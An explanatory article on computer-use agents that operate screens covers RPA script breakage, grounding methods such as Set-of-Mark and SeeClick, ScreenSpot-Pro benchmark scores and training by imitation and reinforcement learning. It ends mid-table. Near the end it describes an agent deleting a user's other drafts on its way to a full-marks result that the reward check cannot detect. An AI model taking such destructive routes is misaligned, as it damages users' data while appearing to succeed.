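# Human Interfaces as a Barrier to AI: Screens, Controls and the Agents That Operate Them

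## The claim that interfaces made for people keep machines out

A human interface is the part of a system that a person sees and operates, such as a screen, a control panel or a set of levers. Most software and much machinery can be operated only through one. To file a tax return or stop a pump, a person has to read a display and then press, type or turn something. For a long time this looked like a natural limit on artificial intelligence, since a program might reason well about taxes or pumps and still be unable to file the return or stop the pump.

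AI companies have since released computer-use agents, systems that read a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) discusses early versions from OpenAI and Anthropic. People have meant several different things by the old limit, and how much of it remains depends on which meaning is used.

To claim back a taxi fare, for example, an employee logs in to a reimbursement website, presses "New claim", fills in boxes for the amount, date and category, and presses "Submit". Those boxes and buttons make up a graphical user interface (GUI), a screen of windows, icons, menus and fields that a person operates with a pointer, touch or keyboard.

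Some websites also have an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that lets one program operate another without a screen. If the portal had one, the payroll program could send a single message with the name of an operation ("create claim") and its arguments (42.50, 3 October, taxi), and get a claim number back. According to Zhu and Cai, such a call makes it easy for the service to check who is calling, reject malformed arguments, log the request and answer in a fixed format. This portal has no API because the firm that bought it wanted a web page for its employees, and the vendor sold it one.

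Browsers and operating systems also keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls on the screen with their names and roles ("text box, Amount, empty"; "button, Submit"). It exists so that screen readers can speak the page aloud to blind users, but any program can read it. So even a portal without an API has a partly machine-readable description of its controls.

### The argument, step by step

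Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. Many systems have a human interface and no other.
2. Operating a human interface takes sight, pointing, knowledge of conventions (a greyed-out button does nothing, an asterisk marks a required field) and memory of the task in hand.
3. Programs lack these abilities.
4. So programs cannot operate those systems.

The opening premise is solid. Zhu and Cai observe that many important applications have APIs that are incomplete or closed to outsiders. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, describe a typical case from Brazil. A breast specialist kept her patients' records on one platform, the laboratory published its reports on its own website, and nothing connected the two. So she looked up each patient by name and downloaded each mammography report by hand. The laboratory's site had no download button, so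 she had to use the print option. It also listed exams on cards with inconsistent titles, some blank.

The claim that operating a screen is hard for models as well as people also has support. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) argue that a GUI requires a language model both to plan the task and to work out the low-level clicks that lead to each function. They propose using ordinary code for the clicking, on the ground that much of it is deterministic and needs no intelligence.

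The claim goes too far when it states flatly that programs lack the abilities to use human interfaces. Recent writing tends to defend a milder version. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that browser pages suit users and APIs suit developers, so neither suits an AI agent, and it proposes a separate interface for agents alone. According to *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026), an agent can't necessarily read or act on a site just because people can easily find it. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) contrasts screens, which designers optimise for navigation and usability, with an "agent interface" of structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution. These are complaints about efficiency and reliability, and an agent that does poorly on both can still file the taxi claim.

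### By accident, on purpose, and for want of a body

"Machines cannot use it" covers at least three situations, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The reimbursement portal excludes programs by accident, because its designers built it for employees and didn't consider software. A program that learns to read the page hasn't broken through a defence, so nobody has a reason to redesign the page in response.

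Other interfaces exclude programs on purpose. A familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a website test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues planned to run recorded tasks on 137 popular websites but had to drop 17. Some of those sites had shut down, but others presented a CAPTCHA or a two-step log-in, even though the researchers were using a browser driver built to escape detection. Site owners can strengthen such defences once programs get past them.

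Some controls have to be moved physically. A handwheel on a valve has no screen, and even a program that fills in web forms perfectly can't turn it without a robot or a motor.

A single system can combine all three kinds of barrier. A water company's billing page may be merely awkward, its log-in may be a deliberate filter, and its oldest valves may be iron ones that must be turned by hand. The four-step argument is about the accidental kind, where programs have the longest record.

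### Programs that pressed buttons before there were agents

In screen scraping, a program reads data off another program's display or repeats a user's actions on it. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes the traditional screen scraper as a tool that recorded and replicated precise mouse interactions.

Software companies automated clicking to test their programs, because any new version may break a button and pressing every button by hand after each change is slow. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey, describes some of the early tools. "Monkey" tests performed random actions on an interface, which found bugs but wasted most of the attempts. In 2001 Memon and colleagues published a planner that generated test sequences by searching for operations that lead from a starting state of the interface to a goal state.

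Robotic process automation (RPA), which involves no physical robots, brought the technique into the office. An RPA script copies structured data out of one application, applies some rules and types the result into another. According to *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020), its strength is that it works with existing applications much as a human user does, without changing them or their code. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* calls this approach "outside-in" and adds that office staff can set out the steps themselves in a flowchart, without an IT project.

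Contrary to the argument, a program can operate a system that has no API through its human interface, and it can do so very well. Schulz and colleagues wrote a script that did this for the laboratory portal and ran it twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients. Over the two runs, it collected all 142 reports it should have, along with five documents it should not have.

The program can do this without seeing the screen or understanding what a mammogram is because the person who wrote the script used their own sight and understanding to prepare a list of places and actions for it to follow. The second premise therefore needs correcting along with the third. Sight and understanding are necessary for someone using the screen for the first time, but a program can follow stored instructions without them for as long as those instructions remain correct.

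A few researchers tried to let programs read the screen themselves. *User Interface Softbots* explains that interface agents at the time usually worked through an API or needed access to source code. Zettlemoyer and St. Amant (1999), in *A visual medium for programmatic control of interactive applications*, presented VisMap, which needed neither. It used image processing to identify objects in the pixels of a Windows display, then produced mouse and keyboard actions. One program built on it played solitaire unaided. Solitaire is a narrow test, since its rules are fixed and the cards look the same in every game, but the program was already operating a graphical interface from its pixels in 1999.

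In *The user interface as an agent environment*, St. Amant and Zettlemoyer also argued that screens might suit machines rather well. Planning programs, the AI systems that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, often assume that actions have predictable effects, that nothing changes between one action and the next, and that the program can inspect the current state. Critics could fairly say that no kitchen or street is like that, but the two researchers reported a "striking correspondence" between these assumptions and the properties of a GUI. A dialog box mostly stays the same until the user acts, and a button mostly does the same thing each time. On this view, a desktop is among the easier places for a machine to act, partly because of the human-centred design that was supposed to keep programs out.

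### What happens when a button moves

The "mostly" in those sentences is where the scripts came to grief. Suppose someone records a taxi claim on the reimbursement portal, and the recorder stores positions in pixels, measured from the top left corner of the window:

- click at (640, 310), the Amount box, and type 42.50
- click at (640, 370), the Date box, and type 3 October
- click at (812, 540), the Submit button

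The form also has a "Save draft" button, 60 pixels above Submit. The script works for months, until the finance department adds a one-line notice about travel rules at the top of the page, which moves everything below it down by 60 pixels. The script's first click now lands on empty space above the form, so the 42.50 is not entered. The next click, aimed at the Date box, hits the Amount box, and the script types the date there. The last click, aimed at Submit, hits "Save draft". The script finishes without an error, and the employee believes the claim has been submitted, but it has only been saved as a draft with the date in the Amount box.

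*UFO2* (2025), a paper on a system of desktop agents, also says that reordering some buttons or relabelling a menu can silently break a script in commercial RPA tools. The silence is arguably worse than the breakage itself, because nobody looks for the fault.

Later tools stopped relying on positions. A browser draws a web page from an underlying structure, the Document Object Model (DOM), and a script can ask for an element of that structure by name. For example, a script might use a locator to find the element whose identifier is "submit-btn", then click it. The script still works if the button moves down the page. But if a developer changes the identifier to "send-claim" while tidying the code, the script finds nothing and stops, even though the page looks the same to an employee. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (Brisset, Rouvoy and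 colleagues, 2021) identifies these locators as the major cause of breakage in automation scripts.

A script can fail even when the site has not changed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel site with a drop-down list for each child's age. A script sets the first child's age to five, then opens the second child's list to choose seven. The first list, which also contains "7 years old", is still in the DOM for a moment too brief for a person to notice. The script targets the entry in that list, the list disappears, and the click fails.

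Breakages like these are common enough that researchers study them. *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Tonella and two co-authors, 2016) classifies 1,065 of them from 453 versions of popular web applications. Zhang and colleagues found the highest failure rates. They took tasks that people had carried out on real websites in mid-2023, turned them into scripts, one for each of 120 sites, and ran them in late 2024. All 120 failed. The researchers repaired every script by hand until it passed, then ran the set again about six months later, and 98 failed. They attributed 50 of those failures to incidental changes to the page caused by unrelated development work.

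These numbers overstate how fragile an average script is. The script tested for each site was the longest one available, which has the most places to break. The first round also came after a year and a half without maintenance, whereas a firm that depended on a script would have patched it along the way. Still, 98 failures out of 120 within half a year means a lot of repair work, which explains why RPA settled in the parts of office work that rarely change.

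In a follow-up to the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the 98 broken scripts to o3, a language model from OpenAI, together with the error message and a labelled screenshot of the page where each script had stopped. The model could propose up to five fixes, and a repair counted if any one of them got the script past the failed step. It repaired 81 of the scripts. Its failures included problems like the drop-down one, where timing matters and a still image shows little. In the common case, where a control had been renamed or moved, a model that could see the page could usually find it. If a model can do that after a script breaks, it might as well be used to find the control before every click.

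### Looking again after every action

The survey *GUI Agents* defines a computer-use agent as a system that observes the interactive elements on a device's screen and uses them by clicking, typing or tapping, as a person would. In practice, the model receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both. Software called the harness passes these observations to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Each round of observing and acting is called a step.

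Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop in the notation of control theory. For an agent that works from screenshots it comes to three lines:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

$$y_t = \text{Screenshot}(s_{t+1})$$

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t, y_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the computer, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $T$ is the computer's response, and $y_t$ is a picture of the outcome. The model, $\pi$, picks the next action from that picture and from $c_t$, its running record of the task. Only the top line applies to a replayed script. Its next action is the next entry in the file, regardless of what the picture would have shown. In control theory, this makes it an open-loop system, and its errors accumulate because no feedback corrects them. The agent is a closed-loop system, but *GUI Agents* treats its task as one of partial observation, since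 a screenshot leaves out most of the computer's state, such as the contents of a window hidden behind another.

An invented run through the reimbursement portal shows the difference. The user's instruction is "Claim my 42.50 taxi fare from 3 October 2026."

| Step | What the screen shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with "New claim" and "My claims" | Clicks "New claim" |
| 2 | A pop-up about travel rules, covering the form | Clicks "Close" |
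| 3 | An empty form | Clicks the Amount box and types 42.50 |
| 4 | 42.50 in the Amount box, Date still empty | Clicks the Date box and types 3 October 2026 |
| 5 | A red outline around the date and the words "Use YYYY-MM-DD" | Selects the text and types 2026-10-03 |
| 6 | A valid date, Category still empty | Clicks the Category list |
| 7 | The open list: Hotel, Meals, Taxi | Clicks "Taxi" |
| 8 | A complete form with "Submit" at the bottom | Clicks "Submit" |
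| 9 | "Claim 1187 received" | Stops and gives the user the claim number |

A script recorded before the pop-up was added would have typed the fare into the travel rules. The agent closes the pop-up when it sees one and would otherwise go straight to the form. The user's instruction doesn't include the date format, so the agent gets it from the error message, as an employee would. It ends the task when it sees the confirmation page, whereas a script would stop after its last line.

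VisMap already used this loop to go from pixels to actions, but the part that chooses the actions has changed. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) dates the current phase to 2023, with models that take in screenshots and written instructions together and can interpret unfamiliar interfaces. Each row of the table requires the abilities in the original argument. The model has to find "Close" in the screenshot and turn it into a place to click (researchers call this grounding), recognize that a red outline means a mistake, and retain for seven screens the fact that the fare was for a taxi.

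When an interface does not change, a script works better than an agent that has to look at the screen. Schulz and colleagues ran an agent on the laboratory portal alongside their script, with the same patients on the same days. The agent judged 96.5% of the listed exams correctly and took 207 seconds per patient, while the script judged 98.9% correctly and took 16 seconds. The agent's results also varied more, with five reports missed in the first round and none in the second. The agent ran on a small, inexpensive model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one might have matched the script's accuracy. More importantly, the portal's layout did not change during the trial, so the agent was never tested on the kind of change that breaks a script.

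A model may also receive a new screenshot and not use it. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which a language model receives the result of its last action but continues with its earlier plan regardless. They also warn that agents trained on demonstrations may repeat a fixed sequence and be unable to recover when the page differs. On the reimbursement portal, such an agent would receive the screenshot with the date outlined in red, but still move on to the category and press "Submit".

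## Finding the right control on a screen

When the pop-up covers the taxi claim, deciding to close it is planning, and finding the "Close" button to press is grounding. Grounding takes more than reading, because the word "Submit" might appear both in a heading, "Submit a new claim", and on the button, and a program that reads both perfectly still has to press the right one. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes an action on a web page as an element, an operation and a value. When the agent corrects the date in the taxi claim, these are the Date box, "type" and "2026-10-03". The model writes its intention as a sentence, and ordinary code can extract the operation and value from that sentence reasonably well, but identifying the element is the hard part.

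### Picking the control from a list

A web page's code already lists its elements, so an agent can choose from that list instead of pointing to a spot on the screen. The harness collects the elements from the page code or the accessibility tree. A small ranking model scores each element against the task and keeps the most likely ones. The main model then picks one in a multiple-choice question, and the browser, which already has each element's position, clicks it. Zheng and colleagues kept 50 candidates and showed them in groups of 17, with "none" as an extra option.

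The ranking exists because page code is long. One page in the paper has 423 elements, and its code is 186,490 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads). A screenshot of the same page takes 1,445 tokens.

This method depends on the labels developers gave the controls. If nobody named the paper-clip icon for attaching a receipt in the reimbursement portal, its entry in the list reads only "button". Sometimes the relevant words belong to a neighbouring element, or five rows of a table each have an identical "Edit" button. If the ranking model drops the right element, none of the remaining choices is correct. Some applications may not provide a list at all. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *SeeClick* that structured text is hard to get from iOS and desktop applications, and that it leaves out layout, images and icons.

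### Numbers drawn on the screenshot

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, went back to the picture. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, could describe a scene well but gave poor coordinates for the things in it. Their method, Set-of-Mark, spares it the coordinates:

1. A segmentation model cuts the image into regions.
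2. A program draws a number on each region.
3. GPT-4V looks at the marked image and answers with a number, say 7.
4. The program looks up where region 7 is.

When every numbered mark sits at the centre of its region, some marks overlap in a crowded image, and marks on very small regions hide them. Yang and colleagues therefore mark the smallest regions first, keep each later mark off the regions already marked, and shift a mark slightly to one side when it would cover its own region.

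Marking elements with boxes and numbers worked well on photographs, but Zheng and colleagues had much less success with it on web pages, which are denser. They examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action and then picked the wrong mark. In 54% of them, the intended element had no mark and the model made one up. In the other 46%, the model found the element but gave the wrong number.

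Researchers measured how much of GPT-4V's trouble on the web came from grounding, which means matching the action it intended to the right element on the page. On a set of 30 recorded tasks, the model got 20.3% of steps right when it chose among numbered marks and 39.1% when it chose from a text list. It got 16.1% right when it described the element's text and type and a program searched the page for a match. When people read the model's sentences and picked out the element it meant, 61.9% of steps were right.

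At the start of 2024, GPT-4V could often identify the right control but not indicate where it was. The difference was smaller over whole tasks on live websites, where the model completed 46 of 90 tasks (51.1%) when a person did the pointing and 34 (37.8%) when it used the text list. Nearly half the tasks failed even with a person pointing, so locating controls better would not have fixed them.

### Coordinates straight from the picture

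The remaining method uses neither the list nor the marks. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and answers with coordinates written as ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-VL, to do this and called the result SeeClick. A typical answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down.

Training the model required many examples of instructions paired with the correct screen position, which can be collected from web pages with little effort. From about 300,000 pages, the researchers took elements with visible text and elements that show a short description when the pointer rests on them. These descriptions provided text for icons, and the browser supplied the position of each element. With data from phone apps and general image tasks added, the training set had about a million examples.

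ScreenSpot, built to test SeeClick, contains more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, with over 1,200 instructions. GPT-4V located 16.2% of the targets described in the instructions, and SeeClick located 53.4%. Icons were harder to find than text. On phone screens, SeeClick found 78.0% of the text targets and 52.0% of the icons.

A method that needs only a picture works on any screen, so it matters most to the old argument that human interfaces are a barrier to AI. It is also the hardest for the model, which has to produce exact coordinates for a place it has only seen. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* proposes markers that work like gridlines on a map, so that the model can adjust a known coordinate instead of generating one from scratch.

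Models sometimes find the right control but give its coordinates on the wrong scale. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked models for pixel positions on 1024×768 screenshots, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000. The middle of the screen is (500, 500) on that scale and (512, 384) in pixels, so a harness that treats the answer as pixels clicks 116 pixels too low. Gemini scored 3.1%, which rose to 78.1% after the researchers converted its answers to pixels.

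### A 24-pixel icon on a large screen

Most grounding tests use the same scoring rule. An annotator draws a box around the target, with its left and right edges at $x_1$ and $x_2$ and its top and bottom edges at $y_1$ and $y_2$. A predicted point $(x, y)$ is a hit if

$$x_1 \le x \le x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad y_1 \le y \le y_2$$

and a miss otherwise, whether it lands three pixels away or on the far side of the screen.

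On a 4K monitor, which is usually 3840 by 2160 pixels, an icon 24 pixels square covers 576 of 8,294,400 pixels, or about 0.007% of the screen. If the icon's left edge is at horizontal position 3000, a click aimed at its center, 3012, misses if it lands 15 pixels too far right, at 3027.

Many models never received all 576 pixels of a 24-by-24-pixel icon on a 3840-by-2160 screen, because they accepted only small images and the harness had to shrink the screenshot first. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives limits of 1344 by 1344 pixels for UGround, a model built for grounding, and 448 by 448 for Qwen-VL. At a width of 1344, the icon is 8.4 pixels across. Shrinking the whole screen to a 448-pixel square makes the icon 2.8 pixels wide and 5 high, which leaves the model about 14 pixels to tell a printer from a pair of scissors.

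Shrinking the screenshot also makes pointing less precise, because each pixel of width in the small image covers 8.6 pixels on the real screen. Coordinates with two decimals, such as SeeClick's "(0.49, 0.40)", are even less precise, because each step of 0.01 moves the click 38.4 pixels sideways. An icon 24 pixels wide can fall between two neighbouring positions, where the model can't click it.

The obvious remedy is to crop the screenshot. A crop 1024 pixels square keeps the icon at its full 24 pixels, and the icon fills about eight times as much of the image as before. But the agent has to know which part to keep.

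### ScreenSpot-Pro, from 2025 to 2026

Li and colleagues built a test, ScreenSpot-Pro, from targets like this one. It has 1,581 instructions for 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, along with everyday operations in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience with the software captured their own screens while they worked. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot.

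Scores at launch were very low. The best model, OS-Atlas-7B, located 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, located 0.8%. OS-Atlas found 28.1% of the text targets but only 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues explain that professional programs are designed for users who already know the icons, many of which have meanings that rarely appear in the web data used to train models.

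Cropping raised OS-Atlas's score to 40.2%. The model made a first guess on the full screen, then a second on a crop around that guess. Adding GPT-4o to direct the search raised the score to 48.1%. GPT-4o suggested likely areas of the screen based on general knowledge of software, such as that a "new" button tends to be near a "delete" button, and OS-Atlas did the pointing. GPT-4o could barely hit any targets on its own, but it was good at suggesting where to look, much as GPT-4V had been good at choosing what to press on the web.

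ScreenSpot-Pro uses harder screens than most office work involves. Li and colleagues turned monitor scaling off, so controls appeared at their smallest, whereas many people with a 4K screen set it to enlarge everything. If a worker had two monitors, the screenshot covered both. Scores depend heavily on which screens a test uses. In *BiGrounder* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 91.8% on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected edition of the original test, and 65.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

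Even so, scores on the harder test have climbed quickly. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a small model that narrows its focus in stages. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) combined two open models and reached 85.3%, which put it at the top of the test's official leaderboard. The highest figure comes from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
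|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o directing the search | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Small model that narrows its focus in stages | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Two open models with cropping | 85.3% | Phoulady and Phoulady |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% | OpenAI |
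| GPT-5.5 with cropping | 87.9% | Phoulady and Phoulady, from another paper |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% | OpenAI |

"No tools" presumably means that the model could not run code to crop or enlarge the screenshot. If so, Astra did better with the whole image than GPT-5.5 did with crops. However, these are the company's own figures, published for its launch. The Claude figure comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. The official leaderboard did not include Astra's score when Phoulady and Phoulady led it.

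Small gaps between rows deserve little weight, because the same model can score very differently in different papers. *BiGrounder* reports a score of 64.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) reports a starting score of 31.7% for the same model on the same test. This gap of more than 30 points most likely comes from differences in prompts, image sizes or coordinate conventions.

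### Tests that the developers did not run

PointerBench is a useful check on company figures because researchers at Sapienza University of Rome and the company Warmwind tested models from several developers on the same 1,500 tasks. Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%. The main comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

The averages combine very different scores for different kinds of target. All three models hit at least 97% of the spreadsheet targets and 81% or 82% of those in professional applications, but only 69.6%, 63.2% and 53.4% of text targets. Text tasks might involve clicking on one character, placing the cursor between two words or drawing a tight box around a phrase. Fable 5 hit 90.2% of whole words but 70.4% of single characters. These errors are less serious for an agent than they look, because it can often click roughly in the right place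 and move the cursor with the arrow keys.

Icons are harder to avoid. They make up 38% of the professional examples but 57% of the failures across models. Sacco and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching an intended action to the right icon, which partly depends on knowing what the icon means.

Models still miss some controls because they don't see them clearly enough. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that has a model examine part of the screen more closely before it answers. The method raised the open model Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 14.1% to 40.6% on icons in engineering software and from 35.8% to 67.9% on icons in office software. It didn't train the model in what the icons mean, so the model must have recognized many of them once it could see them, though it still missed most of the engineering icons.

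Zooming can also cause errors, because a crop can cut off the toolbar or panel that tells two similar icons apart. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Phoulady and Phoulady found that a second, enlarged look corrected 184 of their main model's misses but turned 42 of its hits into misses. Their combined system did worse on UI-Vision, a test covering 83 desktop applications, where it reached about 72%.

### What a 7% miss rate means over many clicks

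Astra's 92.7% leaves a miss rate of about 7%. If every click has a 93% chance of landing, and no click affects any other, the chance that $n$ clicks in a row all land is

$$P(n) = 0.93^n$$

The taxi claim has eight steps that need the pointer. If each click has a 93% chance of hitting its target, all eight would succeed 56% of the time ($0.93^8 \approx 0.56$). A task with 20 clicks would go through without a miss 23% of the time, and one with 50 clicks 3% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures would make even the best model in the table useless for a long form.

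This calculation assumes that every click is equally hard, that misses are independent, and that a single miss ruins the task. Zheng and colleagues' 2024 results show how far off this kind of multiplication can be. With the text list, GPT-4V got about 40% of steps right on tasks that averaged around seven actions, which multiplies out to a completion rate of about 0.2%. The model actually completed 3.3% of the tasks on recorded pages, where one wrong step meant failure, and 37.8% on live websites.

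Part of the gap between 0.2% and 3.3% arose because many tasks were short, with 37 of the 90 taking four actions or fewer. The much larger jump to 37.8% came from letting the model act on live pages. The researchers attribute this jump to tasks that can be completed in several ways, when the recording contains just one. A live page also lets an agent notice a mistake and correct it.

Some clicks are also harder than others. The reimbursement portal has large buttons with words on them, while ScreenSpot-Pro is full of small icons from professional software, so 7% is probably too high for the portal. Misses also cluster, because a model that doesn't recognize a certain icon in AutoCAD will tend to miss it every time, but may fill in a long form of labelled boxes without an error. For a given average miss rate, this clustering leaves more tasks free of misses than the formula predicts and makes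 a few tasks close to impossible.

The scoring rule is too strict, so some clicks that would have worked count as misses. On a shop's page, a product's photograph and name often lead to the same place, but the annotator's box surrounds only one. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the clicks of three open models on two working web applications and compared each click's effect with that of the intended click. About one in five of the misses on a code-sharing site had the right effect, as did about one in three on an online shop. This happens mostly on web pages. When the researchers checked misses on ScreenSpot-v2 by eye, they found that 14.4% of those on web screenshots would have worked, compared with 0.9% of those on desktop screenshots. ScreenSpot-Pro consists of desktop screenshots, so few of Astra's misses there are likely to be harmless.

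The largest correction is for retries. A grounding test allows one answer per screenshot, but an agent gets a new screenshot after it acts, so if it clicks on a menu and the menu doesn't open, it can click again. The table below assumes that the agent notices every miss, that a miss changes nothing, and that the agent gets one more try. In the middle column, the second try succeeds as often as the first. In the last column, it succeeds only half the time, because whatever misled the model is still on the screen.

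| Clicks in the task | No second try | Second try lands 93% of the time | Second try lands 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 96% | 75% |
| 20 | 23% | 91% | 49% |
| 50 | 3% | 78% | 17% |

The values in the columns differ widely, so it matters a lot whether a model's second attempt is independent of its first. Phoulady and Phoulady's experiment offers some evidence. Their system compares the model's guess from the full screen with its guess from an enlarged crop, and accepts the second if the two are within 1% of the screen's width and height. On ScreenSpot-Pro it accepted 1,191 answers this way, of which 117 (9.8%) were wrong, about half of all the system's errors. In each of these cases, the model chose nearly the same wrong spot both times.

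That second look took place before any click, so the agent had no new evidence that its first guess was wrong. After a click, the agent can use what changed on the screen to correct a miss, provided the change is visible and can be undone. *ConClick* (2026) sorts wrong clicks into those that land on empty background and those that land on another element. A click on the background usually does nothing, and the agent loses one step. A click on another element triggers that element's action. On the reimbursement portal, an agent that hits "Save draft" above "Submit" can read that it has saved a draft, and then submit the claim. If the neighbouring button is "Delete claim", the agent may not be able to undo the mistake.

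## Learning to click, type and recover from mistakes

To submit a claim after clicking "Save draft" by mistake, an agent must have learned that saving a draft doesn't submit the claim, and that the portal will have some way to open the draft and send it. The model learns this in training, partly by copying recorded sessions and partly by attempting tasks and getting a score, rather than from rules written by developers.

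### A few actions for every program

Before training starts, developers fix the action space, which is the list of things the model can do at each step. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Lite*, describe an open platform for training and testing agents that uses one list for desktops and browsers. Its main actions are these:

| Action | What the model must supply | Use in the taxi claim |
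|---|---|---|
| Click | Position, mouse button, number of clicks | Press "New claim" |
| Drag | Start and end positions | Pull a photo of the receipt into the form |
| Scroll | Direction, amount, position | Bring "Submit" into view |
| Type | Text | Enter 42.50 |
| Key press | One or more keys | Press Tab to reach the next box |
| Wait | Length of time | Let the confirmation page load |

Phones have their own list of actions, with taps, swipes and pinches. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes an agent of the same name that has two additional actions, one to end the task and another to ask the user for information or confirmation.

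The actions in the table are not specific to claims or taxis, so the same model can go from the reimbursement portal to a drawing program without a new connection. *OSWorld* (2024), a test of tasks in real desktop applications, also uses such mouse and keyboard actions. The drawback is the number of choices. *CUA-Lite* gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, which makes about a million possible clicks on every screen, nearly all of them useless.

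### A score for the final state

The loop of screenshots and actions becomes a learning problem once someone adds a score. As before, the model $\pi$ picks each action $a_t$ from the screenshot $y_t$ and its record of the task, $c_t$. Let $s_T$ be the state of the computer when the agent stops, and let $R$ be a program that inspects it:

$$r = R(s_T), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

Training searches for the version of $\pi$ with the highest average $r$ over many tasks. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The portal's empty claim form looks the same before the agent files the claim and when it returns afterward, so the model also needs its record of earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues found that a small model did about as well with only the latest screenshot as with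 the last four, as long as it kept the text of every step.

For the taxi claim, $R$ could be 1 if the portal's database contains exactly one submitted claim, for 42.50, dated 3 October 2026, in the taxi category, and 0 otherwise, whatever route the agent took. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test on Android phones, where a messaging task counts as complete only when the message is in the phone's message database, so a screen that looks right is not enough.

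Someone has to write these checks. A mathematics exercise comes with an answer to compare against, but a task on a screen starts with only an instruction and a running computer, as *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A check on the final state also misses what the agent did along the way. An agent that deleted an employee's other drafts and then retyped them would get full marks for the taxi claim. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) admit in *CUA-Gym* that their rewards do not distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) argues more broadly that current training centres on finishing tasks and gives models little practice in recognizing risks.

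### Copying recorded sessions

In imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, the model sees what a person saw at each step and learns to predict what the person did next. If $a_t^*$ is the recorded action, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^* \mid c_t, y_t)$$

A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives the recorded click a 90% chance, but 4.6 if it gives the click a 1% chance, and training changes the model much more in the second case. A recorded session of thirty actions supplies thirty corrections, one for each action.

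According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), imitation works well for short tasks but poorly when errors compound or a task requires recovery. If the employees in the recordings never hit "Save draft" by accident, the recordings contain no screens with an unwanted draft. A model that makes this mistake then faces a screen unlike those it learned from, which makes another mistake more likely.

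Recordings of people making and fixing mistakes are therefore valuable. The human sessions recorded for *Qwen-CUA* include such fixes, made during long tasks on desktops full of personal files. The people recorded didn't write down their reasons for each action, so the team had a language model supply a reason for every step and discarded the reasons that didn't fit the screen or the action.

Agents seem to learn a good deal more from example sessions that include written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on sessions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed successfully. Removing GPT-5.5's reasoning from those sessions lowered the trained model's score by 7.6 points on desktop tasks, 11.3 in the browser and 5.4 on phones.

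### Thirty correct actions and one reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the recording with trial and error. The agent attempts a task, the checking program scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The agent also gets practice at repairing its own mistakes. *UI-Mate* (2026) uses imitation to teach its model to produce valid actions and aim them, and reinforcement learning to improve planning, progress tracking and error recovery.

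But a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. Suppose a task takes thirty correct actions, one wrong action ruins it, and the agent picks correctly at each step with probability $p$. The agent then earns a reward with probability $p^{30}$. The last column of the table below gives the chance that sixteen attempts in a row all fail.

| Chance of a correct action | Chance of thirty in a row | Chance that all sixteen attempts fail |
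|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a billion | Almost 100% |
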